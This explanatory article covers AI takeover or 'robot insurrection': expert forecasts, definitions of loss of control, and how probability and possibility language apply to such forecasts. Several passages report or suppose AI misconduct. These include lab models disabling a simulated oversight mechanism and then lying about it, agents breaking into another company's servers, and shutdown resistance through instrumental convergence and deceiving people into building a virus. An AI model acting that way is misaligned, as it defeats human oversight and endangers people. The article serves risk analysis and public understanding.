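# Robot insurrection as an unlikely but possible event: how experts judge its probability and its date

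## What a robot insurrection would be

A robot insurrection, or robot uprising, is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems act against human control and take lasting power from humans. Researchers more often call it an AI takeover. The systems may have robot bodies or may only be software in a data centre. People who study AI disagree about whether a takeover could happen, and many who think it possible consider it unlikely and decline to name a date.

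In 2014 the journalist Dylan Love interviewed Ryan Calo, an assistant professor of law at the University of Washington who worked on robot ethics and policy, for an article that The Journal ran as *Is a Terminator-style robot apocalypse a possibility?* Love wrote that Calo "does not see a machine uprising ever happening", but the word "ever" was Love's. Calo said only that he did not believe machines would reach "strong" or general AI, meaning intelligence as broad as a human's, "in the foreseeable future".

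Twelve years later, in September 2026, Live Science published *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an essay by a physicist who had helped set up the University of Surrey's institute for people-centred AI. He thinks a Hollywood-style war against humanity is unlikely and expects AI to end up as an "expensive disappointment". The same month, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to CNN for a story that Scripps News published as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He called the death of every person on the planet "the most likely outcome".

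The three men are predicting different things. Calo expected no uprising because he thought research would not advance fast enough to produce machines capable of one. The Surrey physicist's forecast is about what such a machine would do. He accepts that a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) might in theory outwit its makers, but he points out that AI depends on electricity, cooling, scarce chips and technicians. He suspects that a system clever enough to win a war would also see that it would defeat itself by wrecking its own supply lines. Soares's forecast is of extinction, and it is conditional. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky call extinction the most likely outcome "if we rush into creating smarter-than-human AI", and they add that the book's title does not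 express complete certainty.

So Calo could have been right about the research, and Soares could be right about what follows if it succeeds. But Soares and the physicist disagree about how long AI will depend on people, which is a narrower dispute than their headlines suggest. The physicist says it will "at least for the foreseeable future". Soares expects the dependence to end once robots can build power plants and factories that make more robots, and he thinks humans could pass that point without noticing.

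### From Čapek's robots to software agents

Stories about intelligent machines are older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes such machines, though they never take control. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing cited the novel the one time he raised the danger of machines taking control, in a piece published after his death. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*. Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef, and it derives from *robota*, Czech for the forced labour of serfs. The play's robots are creatures of flesh, which a factory makes from synthetic organic matter and sells worldwide as cheap workers. They rebel, storm the factory and kill everyone in it except a builder, Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Later they search for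 other surviving humans and find none.

Researchers now worry about an uprising that could happen even if the machines had no bodies to fight with and no grudge against their masters. Popular depictions still include both, as Čapek's did.

The systems under discussion are mostly software agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The usual technical term for the danger is "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. None of these conditions requires a body or an inner life, since the report defines the capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their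 effects. Its examples come from laboratories, where models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. According to the report, published in February 2026, systems could not yet carry out long autonomous operations. That July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

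Sceptics rightly point out that software still needs some way to act on the physical world. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told CNN that he could easily imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replied that making a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order, that one misplaced piece ruins the whole, and that law enforcement already controls the supply chains for such weapons. His objection affects how probable an uprising is, but not how it is defined, because a takeover through deceived humans would still be a takeover. The Surrey physicist thinks that if advanced AI ever did exert control, it would more likely do so by influencing people and institutions than by using killer robots.

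Hardly anyone in the debate relies on the idea that machines would hold a grudge against people. Soares argues that if escaped systems have any goal that more computers would serve, and no concern for people, they will by default remake the world into something humans cannot survive in. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, also thought the greatest problem was a machine indifferent to human welfare, but he drew a nearly opposite conclusion in *Accelerating AI*, a paper Love quoted in 2014. He wrote that indifference is much easier to cure than malevolence, because programmers can make a system weigh human values. The two disagree about whether anyone knows how to do that. The 2026 safety report still describes it as an open scientific problem.

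Official definitions of losing control of an AI differ in how severe the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this could include a fault that blocks a shutdown command for a few hours. The definition in the 2025 edition of the international safety report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

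Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found disagreement of this sort throughout the literature and proposed a scale with two axes: how many people an event harms and how badly, and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is human extinction. An uprising has to take *lasting* power, so it would be at the far end of the second axis. The Hugging Face break-in falls far short of that, because the agents acted outside their authority for days but humanity did not permanently lose any power.

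### An uprising, extinction, misuse and accident

Newspaper accounts tend to confuse a robot uprising with human extinction, with catastrophes that people cause using AI, and with accidents. One source of the confusion is that extinction is an outcome, while the other three are possible causes of it. An uprising, a misuse of AI or an accident could each happen without the other two, and each might kill everyone, many people or nobody. Extinction could also have a different cause, such as an asteroid impact.

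An uprising can leave people alive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* mentions dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity among the ways control might be permanently lost without extinction. Stix and colleagues left this kind of disempowerment out of their scale because its nature is so uncertain, which is understandable but removes one of the central cases. A population living under systems it can no longer direct or switch off has suffered an uprising if those systems took power against resistance.

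If people simply hand power over to AI systems, that is not a robot insurrection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts as loss of control both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. Passive loss can happen even when every system does what its owner asks, if firms and governments delegate one decision after another until nobody can follow what the machines are doing or intervene. This would be an existential catastrophe without an insurrection if it permanently left humanity without power over its future. The term covers both extinction and any severe and permanent loss of that power.

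The AI researcher Toby Walsh worries most about extinction without an uprising. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises five doomsday scenarios that he ranked by plausibility. The most plausible, in his view, is a slow unravelling of society in which AI speeds up harm that humans do to themselves. It involves mass job losses, widespread misinformation, political polarisation and synthetic companions replacing human ones.

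In cases of misuse, the danger comes from the people whose instructions the system obeys. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the Associated Press reporters Ortutay and Chan describe a request, blocked by Anthropic, for help with mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. They also describe a scenario from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which humans oversee and carry out the whole attack, creating new pathogens in a laboratory and releasing them in several places. Ortutay and Chan report that many AI researchers think the danger lies in this kind of misuse.

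The international safety report discusses an in-between case that is harder to classify: someone might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice, because they believe less human control would be good, or because they have grown attached to the system. This is misuse, perhaps a coup, if that person stays in command, but an uprising started by a human if nobody does.

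Accidents are harder to distinguish from an insurrection, because most researchers who fear one think it would also be unintended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test by distinguishing a system that merely behaves unpredictably from one that actively resists correction, which is much harder to recover from. In *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, gives examples of the unpredictable kind: trading algorithms that crash the economy, or power grids that overreact to fluctuations and cut off large parts of the population. These could be disasters, but the systems would not resist an engineer who tried to switch them off. Littman is therefore consistent when he takes such accidents seriously but dismisses the enslavement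 or destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines as "purely science fiction".

By the test of resistance, the best-known thought experiment in the field also counts as an uprising. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that sets out to make as many paper clips as possible and ends by converting the Earth into them. The Surrey physicist treats this as an accident caused by an incomplete intelligence that knows no better, and Ortutay and Chan list it under runaway AI. But the machine can't make paper clips once it is switched off, so preventing that serves its goal, as does acquiring more metal and power. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that a sufficiently goal-directed system will find certain intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and resisting interference, useful for almost any final goal. Walsh objects that this confuses intelligence with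 power, because planning permissions, lawsuits and public anger would stop the machine long before it converted the Earth. He may be right, in which case the uprising would fail.

### What a probability needs

Comparing judgements about these outcomes requires a few terms from probability. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as heads on a fair coin has a credence of 0.5 in rain.

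Grading the evidence for an event is different from giving a credence that it will happen. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They explain that this means supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. It is not a probability, and it does not mean the risk is unlikely. Two readers could accept the verdict and still hold credences of 0.001 and 0.3.

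A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true: a walker's chance of breaking a wrist today is small, but given a fall on ice it is much larger. Conditions get lost easily. Зеркало.az's *ИИ уничтожит человечество с вероятностью 95%* has a headline that translates as "AI will destroy humanity with a probability of 95%". The text beneath it, which passes on a report in *The Times*, has Soares putting human extinction at no less than 95% *if* humanity keeps to its present path. The figure is second-hand and deserves some caution, but the missing "if" matters whatever the exact number. To get from a conditional probability to an overall one, a person has to weigh each branch by its own probability:

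P(extinction) = P(extinction if the path continues) × P(the path continues) + P(extinction if it changes) × P(it changes)

Suppose a reader accepts the 95% chance of extinction if the current path continues, thinks there is a 40% chance that it will continue, and puts the chance of extinction at 1% if it changes. Her overall estimate of the chance of extinction is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 39%. She agrees with Soares about the danger of the path but still thinks humanity will probably survive.

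The *base rate* of an event is how often it has happened in a set of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. If 20 of the 1,000 houses in a district burned down in the past fifty years, the reference class is the houses in that district and the base rate is 2% per fifty years. No such record exists for robot insurrections, so anyone who wants a base rate has to choose a reference class of other kinds of cases, and different choices give very different rates.

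The *horizon* is the period that a probability covers. A strong earthquake in Tokyo is very unlikely this week but quite likely this century. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the probability of human extinction from AI above 10% within ten years, but many people give no horizon, which makes their figures hard to interpret. If the chance is the same every year, 10% within one year amounts to 65% within ten years, while 10% within a century amounts to only about 1% within the coming decade.

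Naming the event is just as important. Someone who says "10% by 2100" might mean human extinction from AI. She might think that half of that risk comes from people misusing AI and half from uprisings, and that one uprising in four would kill everyone. Her probability of an uprising by 2100 would then be 20%, twice the number she gave. A second person might also say "10% by 2100" about extinction from AI, but attribute all of it to misuse and put the chance of an uprising at zero.

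## The difference between possible and probable

Many researchers say only that a robot insurrection is possible and do not estimate its probability. "Possible" has several meanings, and an insurrection may be possible in one sense but impossible in another. A listener cannot infer from any of these senses how probable it is.

### Kinds of possibility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim is logically possible, on the standard definition, if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A robot uprising is logically possible because the idea of machines taking power from their makers contains no contradiction. The existence of dragons is logically possible too, so meeting this definition does little to show how probable an uprising is.

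An event is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. The encyclopedia article *The Epistemology of Modality* gives faster-than-light motion as an example of something physically impossible. A robot uprising would require planning, deception and control of factories, and human beings, who are physical systems, already manage all three. No known law of nature rules out an uprising, unless something prevents computers from ever doing the same, as a few philosophers believe.

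Technological possibility is narrower than physical possibility because it depends on what people can do with the means they have. The encyclopedia's example is a journey from Rome to New York in under three hours, which is physically possible but which travellers cannot make. Much of the disagreement about uprisings concerns this kind of possibility. When Ryan Calo said in 2014 that he did not expect general AI in the foreseeable future, he was doubting the technology, and he could consistently have accepted that an uprising is physically possible.

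Researchers who call an uprising possible usually mean that nothing they know rules it out. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* compares it to a detective's list of suspects, which gets shorter as evidence comes in. Unlike physical possibility, it varies from person to person and from one day to the next.

An event that is possible for all anyone knows need not be possible in any other sense. Nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For all anyone knows, it could be true or false, yet one of those is mathematically impossible. Similarly, someone could justifiably say in 2026 that a robot uprising is possible, and learn later that some obstacle had made it physically impossible all along.

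Philosophers disagree about whose knowledge determines whether something is possible. The simplest view is that only the speaker's does. But suppose Katie says that Laura might be in the living room, and Julia, who knows that Laura flew to Hungary this morning, corrects her. Katie will probably admit that she was wrong, which makes little sense if only her own knowledge matters. Other accounts therefore include what the audience knows, or what a relevant community such as scientists knows. Ian Hacking went further. He described a ship's mate who misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Hacking thought this statement was false, even though nobody knew otherwise, because a more careful reading of the log would show that the ship sank at least thirty miles further south.

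These puzzles matter for AI because companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not. If an outsider says that an uprising within two years is possible, and a developer has unpublished test results that rule it out, the outsider is in Katie's position. If anybody could run the decisive test but nobody has, the outsider is in the mate's position.

On any of these accounts, "possible" covers every probability above zero, including near certainty. Someone who gives an uprising this century a one in two chance and someone who gives it one in two million can both sincerely call it possible. Only people who put the chance at exactly zero disagree, and they are rare even among firm sceptics. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, wanted his colleagues to reserve the word for events whose odds they could not estimate, but most people do not follow this rule.

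### Singer's four preconditions

One way to get beyond bare possibility is to ask what would have to be true for an uprising to succeed. P. W. Singer, who wrote *Wired for War*, a book on military robots, gave a list in 2009, which appears in Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won't Ever Happen*:

1. The machines have some sense of self-preservation and ambition, so that they want power or fear losing it.
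2. They no longer depend on humans for anything.
3. Humans have left out failsafe controls, so nobody can switch the machines off.
4. The machines gain these advantages in a way that takes humans by surprise.

Singer said that these conditions did not exist at the time. Armies were building robots "specifically to go off and get killed", which is the opposite of giving them a survival instinct. The Global Hawk drone could take off and fly by itself, but a person still had to fuel it. He found it odd to imagine that engineers who grew up on the Terminator films would forget an off switch. He also expected people to push back at some stage, since semi-super-intelligent robots would have to come before super-intelligent ones.

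The first two conditions concern the machines themselves, although the second also depends on how far people automate fuel supply, repairs and chip-making. The third is a human failure. The fourth, surprise, depends on both how fast the machines improve and how closely people watch them.

Singer's own comments show that the conditions are less strict than they look. He said a brilliant AI could find a way around the off switch, so an uprising might succeed even if engineers had installed one and the third condition was formally unmet. He also pointed out that Skynet, the computer in the Terminator films, tricks and coerces people into working for it. A system that controlled enough people could take power while it still needed them to refuel the drones. If instrumental convergence is right, nobody has to build in the survival instinct that the first condition requires, because a machine that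 is switched off can't finish its task. The laboratory models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism are some evidence for this, though the researchers' instructions somewhat encouraged the behaviour.

Still, the second and third conditions can be reworded so that a successful uprising really does require them: the machines can get the labour they need whether or not people want to give it, and no working means of stopping them is left. If an uprising requires a condition, there is an exact answer to what happens to its probability when someone learns that the condition holds:

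P(uprising, given that the condition holds) = P(uprising) ÷ P(the condition holds)

Suppose a woman gives an uprising by 2100 a probability of 1%, and thinks it could happen only if machines are able by then to get all the labour they need, which she gives a probability of 20%. If she learns that they will be able to, and learns nothing else, her probability of an uprising rises to 5%. If she had already been 95% sure that they would be able to, it would have risen only to about 1.05%. In both cases she already thought an uprising possible, so only her probability changes. If she learned instead that machines could never get all the labour they need, she would think an uprising impossible and her probability would fall to zero.

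Meeting one precondition makes an uprising more probable, but it doesn't change whether one is possible unless that was the last technological precondition missing. People can influence some conditions more than others. An off switch that works most of the time makes an uprising much less probable, but not impossible if a clever enough system might get around it.

### Adding detail to a scenario

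People often defend the idea of an uprising by describing one in detail. This helps the listener to imagine it, but the more detailed story can't be more probable than the simpler one. The conjunction rule of probability theory is that two things together are never more probable than either of them alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

The rule holds because the second factor is at most 1. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI systems take lasting power by 2100 at 2%. The chance that the systems do so with an engineered virus can be no higher, say 0.5%. The chance that they also ordered the virus from a commercial laboratory is smaller again, say 0.1%.

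People break the rule easily. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the error in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, presumably because an invasion supplied a reason for the break.

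Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of refuting one detailed story and concluding that the general event is improbable. In the example above, a biologist who proved that the virus plan could never work would lower the probability from 2% to 1.5%. Even that reduction may be too large, because a system unable to use a virus might try something else. Eric Xing's objection that pathogens are very hard to make therefore counts against one route to an uprising, and how much it counts against uprisings in general depends on how important that route was.

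In *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary published by CNA in September 2026, Toby Walsh ranked five ways AI might kill everyone, roughly from most vague to most precise. He argued that this order also runs from least to most probable, which at first seems to breach the conjunction rule. Not all of the scenarios involve an uprising.

The vaguest of Walsh's five scenarios is that a superintelligence would do something we can't foresee, just as a dog can't imagine thermonuclear war. The second is Nick Bostrom's paper-clip machine, and the third is a bioweapon. Walsh mentions that Stanford University researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, which a mail-order laboratory made for them. The experiment cost a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. He doubts that a virus could kill everyone, because viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. The fourth scenario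 is a nuclear war that starts because AI gets into the chain of command or feeds the military false intelligence. He thinks the fifth, a slow unravelling of society, is the most probable, and it worries him most.

The conjunction rule applies only where one scenario is a special case of another, so that the general one happens whenever the detailed one does. Walsh's scenarios mostly are not related in this way. A society that falls apart through unemployment and misinformation isn't a special case of the paper-clip machine, so Walsh can think it more probable without breaking the rule. The collapse scenario is also not very precise, since it covers many possible histories, which is one reason it might be probable. In his ranking, "precise" seems to mean something like "made of causes that people already understand".

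Walsh's first entry is ambiguous. If it means that a superintelligence kills everyone by a method no human could have thought of, it excludes viruses and doesn't conflict with the rule. But if it means that a superintelligence kills everyone by any method, it includes killing them with a virus, so the virus scenario can't be more probable than the first entry. Walsh introduces the entry as a reply people give when asked how AI would do it, which fits either reading.

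### Reasoning with possibilities alone

Some philosophers and scientists think that when nobody can justify a probability, it is better to do without one and reason about what is possible. Much of this work is about climate forecasts. The philosopher Joel Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, argues that probabilities based on climate models are typically unreliable to an extent nobody can measure. Agreement among many models is weaker evidence than it looks because the models share assumptions, and researchers have to use those same models to judge how much a particular flaw matters. Around 2010, for example, the leading models could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century only if researchers assumed about ten times as much fresh water as was estimated to have caused past collapses. The number of models that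 predicted a collapse therefore reflected a fault they shared. Opinions about AI may have the same problem, since experts who agree have often read the same few arguments.

In *Varieties of Possibility*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2009) describes a dilemma about which possibilities scientists should report. If they report only what someone has shown to be possible, a policy called modal inductivism, they may leave out the real danger. If they report everything that nobody has shown to be impossible, a policy called modal falsificationism, they let in a great deal of fantasy. Betz suggests avoiding the choice by replacing the single word "possible" with several categories. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) describes a later version of his scheme that has two categories: verified possibilities, which someone has shown to be possible, and unverified ones, which someone has proposed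 but nobody has shown to be either possible or impossible.

It is useful to separate claims about an uprising that have been verified as possible from those that have not, because calling both "possible" hides the difference. We know that software agents can break into another company's servers without authority because OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026. No one has verified that AI systems could hold power for decades against human resistance.

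In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) wanted people to pay more attention to consequences, using "possibilistic thinking" to balance probabilities rather than replace them. Airline passengers know that a crash is extremely unlikely, but they also know how badly one would end, and Clarke thinks it reasonable to worry about both. He adds that hardly anyone who buys life insurance expects to die that day, yet nobody calls the purchase irrational. He had also outlined the flooding of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina caused it.

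Clarke's examples are weaker support for reasoning about an uprising than they seem. Insurers can sell life insurance because they have tables of how many people die at each age. Clarke calls Katrina "predictable and predicted", and there had been many earlier hurricanes to learn from. In a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, he argues that large disasters are too rare to give a meaningful statistical distribution. That is closer to the case of a robot uprising, which has never happened.

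### Possibility theory

Possibility theory is a mathematical version of this kind of reasoning. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced it in 1978, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it in the 1980s. It starts with a list of cases, exactly one of which will turn out to be true. Each case gets a degree of possibility from 0, for impossible, to 1, for fully possible, and at least one case must get 1. An event A may cover several cases, and it has two measures:

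Π(A) = the highest degree of possibility among the cases in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Π is the *possibility* of the event and N its *necessity*. An event is necessary to the extent that the alternatives are impossible. The combined possibility of separate cases is the highest of their individual possibilities, whereas their probabilities add up. If one expert shows that an uprising is fully possible, its possibility is 1, and it stays at 1 if nine more experts show the same.

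Someone who knows nothing that bears on whether there will be an uprising by 2100 can't rule out any of three cases: no uprising, an uprising that leaves people alive, and an uprising that kills everyone. Each case therefore gets a possibility of 1, the maximum. The possibility of an uprising is the higher of the values for the last two cases, so Π(uprising) = 1. Its necessity is N(uprising) = 1 − Π(no uprising) = 1 − 1 = 0. "No uprising" likewise has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.

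Forecasters may give an unprecedented event a probability of 50% when they have nothing else to go on, as John Lawson notes in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024). In *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026), he compares a statistician who has flipped a coin a hundred times and gives even odds on the next flip with a pundit who gives even odds on a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both give the same probability, but only the statistician has evidence for it.

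A 50% probability that reflects only ignorance also depends on how the cases are divided. If the two cases are uprising and no uprising, equal probabilities give an uprising 1/2. With the three cases above, they give it 2/3, though nothing in the world has changed to justify the increase. Katzav similarly criticizes climate scientists who start from equal probabilities. In possibility theory, Π(uprising) is 1 with either division.

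The two measures also set limits on probability. On the usual reading of the theory, N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A) as long as at least one case has a possibility of 1. The limits for three states of mind are as follows.

| State of mind about an uprising | Π | N | Probabilities it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ignorance | 1 | 0 | 0% to 100% |
| "Possible but unlikely" (with 0.2 as an example) | 0.2 | 0 | 0% to 20% |
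| Certain to happen | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Many AI researchers make the judgement in the second row. To call an uprising unlikely, a person has to put its possibility well below 1, which requires some reason to think that an uprising would be surprising. Someone who knew nothing about the subject would have no basis for that judgement.

Lawson, of Utah State University, proposes using the theory in weather forecasting. His 2024 paper is about winter ozone pollution in Utah's Uinta Basin, which builds up when the wind is calm and the snow is deep. In a simplified example, a wind of 1.6 metres per second counts as calm to a degree of 0.77, and 9.3 centimetres of snow counts as deep to a degree of 0.38. High ozone needs both, so its possibility is the lower figure, 0.38, which he describes as "somewhat possible". He argues that forecasters can tell that an event is possible earlier than they can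 tell how probable it is, and that cautious users would value the early warning.

In the 2026 paper, Lawson applies the idea to categories of thunderstorm risk and departs from the classical theory by letting every case fall below 1. In one example, the best-supported category gets only 0.6, and he treats the missing 0.4 as a measure of the forecaster's ignorance. Simple rescaling would give that category a probability of about 44%, but his method gives it about 27% and assigns 40% to "unsure". The limits on probability in the table no longer hold in this version, which he has so far demonstrated only on invented forecasts. Weather forecasters could check the "unsure" figures against whether storms came, but nobody could do that for uprisings.

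### When everything imaginable counts

Critics of reasoning with possibilities usually complain that there are too many of them. The sociologist Frank Furedi made this complaint at length in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), which looks at how societies responded to terrorism and the millennium bug. He thinks the shift from probabilities to possibilities comes from a loss of faith in knowledge and encourages people to dramatise what they do not know. A sharper form of the objection appears in *cry wolf* (2015), which argues that anyone who asks "what can possibly go wrong" keeps inviting the answer "everything".

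Frank Furedi blamed worst-case thinking for the closure of European airspace after an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010. Schneier on Security's *Frank Furedi on Worst-Case Thinking* quotes him as saying that risk assessment tries to calculate the probability of different outcomes, whereas worst-case thinking rests on "an act of imagination". He admitted that he was no expert on volcanic ash, and his example was a poor one because people had already seen the danger. In 1982, ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet near Java. His point is stronger for dangers that nobody has observed, such as a robot insurrection. Steven Pinker raised a related worry in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that humanity has limited money, brainpower and anxiety, and can't worry about every doomsday that someone imagines.

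Another objection is that possibilities don't help people choose between dangers. If an uprising, an asteroid impact and a new plague are all fully possible, the theory gives each the same value, 1. Katzav concedes that the formal theory cannot rank full possibilities, although people do so informally when they call one more remote than another. The philosopher Corey Dethier (2023), in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, doubts that possibilities can replace probabilities. According to Katzav, Dethier complains that possibilists refuse to say anything about extreme outcomes, when a probability distribution would give some information about them.

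Possibilists reply to Furedi's complaint by requiring more than imagination. Betz counts a claim as a serious possibility only if it is consistent with the relevant background knowledge. Katzav thinks a looser standard, which counts anything not known to be false as possible, would be useless in practice. He imagines a six-year-old who suspects that a neighbour of the same age has hacked an offline Minecraft world while the computer was switched off. The child knows too little about hacking to rule this out, but no sensible person would act on it. Requiring consistency with everything that anyone knows, however, would be too demanding, because climate scientists cannot check their forecasts against all of it.

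Katzav's own test is in between. Something is epistemically possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with approximately correct knowledge of the subject's basics. To meet this test, a scientist has to show that circumstances and laws or mechanisms similar to the actual ones could together bring the event about. His example is the claim that carbon emissions will delay the next ice age. Very simple models had predicted a delay, but he thinks it became an established possibility only when models that represented the climate system's structure in three dimensions and over time also predicted one.

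Katzav also separates rare events from events that may be impossible. Supervolcanoes rarely erupt, but they do, so a low probability suits them. Scientists do not yet know whether the collapse of tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could add much to sea levels by 2100, and he argues that a low probability would misrepresent this doubt. If he is right, "unlikely" may also be the wrong word for a robot uprising, which is much more like the ice cliff case than the supervolcano case.

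Katzav's test gives a mixed result for AI. Researchers have seen AI models interfere with oversight in laboratories, and have seen agents break into a company's servers. But nobody has a model of the whole path to a lasting seizure of power that compares with even a crude climate model. The weakest part is the one the Surrey physicist pointed to, where machines have to keep themselves supplied with electricity, chips and repairs. An uprising would therefore be at most a partial possibility in Katzav's terms, perhaps one that deserves research before precautions. Still, the test measures the quality of the available knowledge, and machines could become capable of an uprising before anyone had a model good enough to show it was possible.

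## What people hear in words such as "possible" and "unlikely"

A forecaster who calls a robot uprising "possible" or "unlikely" relies on listeners to understand roughly what she means. American intelligence officers discovered in 1951 that even people who have agreed on the wording together can understand it differently. In March of that year, their agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia and concluded that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

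A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the phrase was meant to convey. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled saying that his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest scattered in between.

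The board members had not noticed that they disagreed, because each of them could sincerely endorse the phrase "serious possibility". The same could easily happen with a joint statement by AI researchers. Fifty of them might sign a sentence calling an AI takeover a serious possibility even though their probability estimates ranged from 1% to 80%.

### Kent's two uses of "possible"

Kent thought his board should have separated events whose odds it could estimate from events whose odds it could not, and should not have put "serious" in front of "possibility". At a racetrack, he wrote, any of ten horses may possibly win, even one with three legs, but a bettor has enough evidence to say the odds against that horse are overwhelming. Intelligence officers often have no such evidence. For example, a foreign government may not yet have decided what it will do, so there is no secret to steal. In those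 cases Kent wanted analysts to write "possible" without a modifier, to alert readers to something important whose odds nobody could estimate, so that they could make contingency plans.

He admitted that people also use "possible", especially in speech, to mean that the odds are low, "say anywhere below 40 or 30 or 20 percent", as when it comes last in the series "certain, probable, possible". He disliked this usage but found it clear enough. He was more troubled when people strengthened a word that meant low odds with a modifier, as in "highly possible". His first rule was therefore that nobody should modify "possible" or its relatives, which also ruled out "just possible" and "distinct possibility".

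The sentence "a robot uprising is possible" means different things in Kent's two uses. In the first, the speaker has considered the question and found no basis for giving odds, while in the second she thinks the odds are low. A government official who hears the second meaning when the speaker intended the first will conclude that experts think the danger is small, when they have declined to estimate it. A listener can also easily make the opposite mistake and think a researcher is admitting complete ignorance when she is privately confident that the chance is under 1%.

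Under Kent's rule, "possible" is unnecessary in the common phrase "possible but unlikely." A speaker who can call an uprising unlikely has already given odds, and "possible" adds only that they are above zero. But ordinary speakers also use the word to show that they take the subject seriously, which "unlikely" alone might not do.

Where analysts could estimate odds, Kent wanted them to choose from five terms. He put "almost certain" at about 93%, "probable" at 75%, "chances about even" at 50%, "probably not" at 30% and "almost certainly not" at 7%, with margins of 5 to 12 points either way. He treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", but a note to his readers explains it as odds of three to one against, or 25%. In a footnote he worried that an analyst who called a 30% chance "improbable" would sound much more dismissive than he intended, since a 30% chance of something important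 is highly significant. This concern applies even more to a robot uprising. A person who gave one a 30% chance by 2100 could correctly call it unlikely on Kent's scale, but few listeners would realize how alarmed she was.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted this and doubted that a writer on speculative matters could convey more than a general impression. One told him he was inventing definitions to give language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss a carefully defined meaning however hard the writer works to convey it. He never got his chart printed inside the back cover of the estimates.

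Kent also wrote that intelligence analysts could not say something was impossible to estimate, because their superiors would ask what they were being paid for or threaten to take the question to someone less informed. AI researchers face similar pressure from interviewers who want a p(doom), an informal figure for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some of the published numbers may therefore come from people who would have preferred to call the event possible without giving odds.

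### Wark's survey of analysts and policy officers

Kent's evidence was one sentence and the recollections of one board. His colleague David Wark studied the problem on a larger scale in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He sent a questionnaire to intelligence offices and a shorter version to policy staffs in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and 240 analysts and 63 policy officers answered. The first part of the questionnaire listed 41 expressions. For each one, respondents marked a probability from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, or rejected the question as not applicable. The second part put some of the expressions into sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed.

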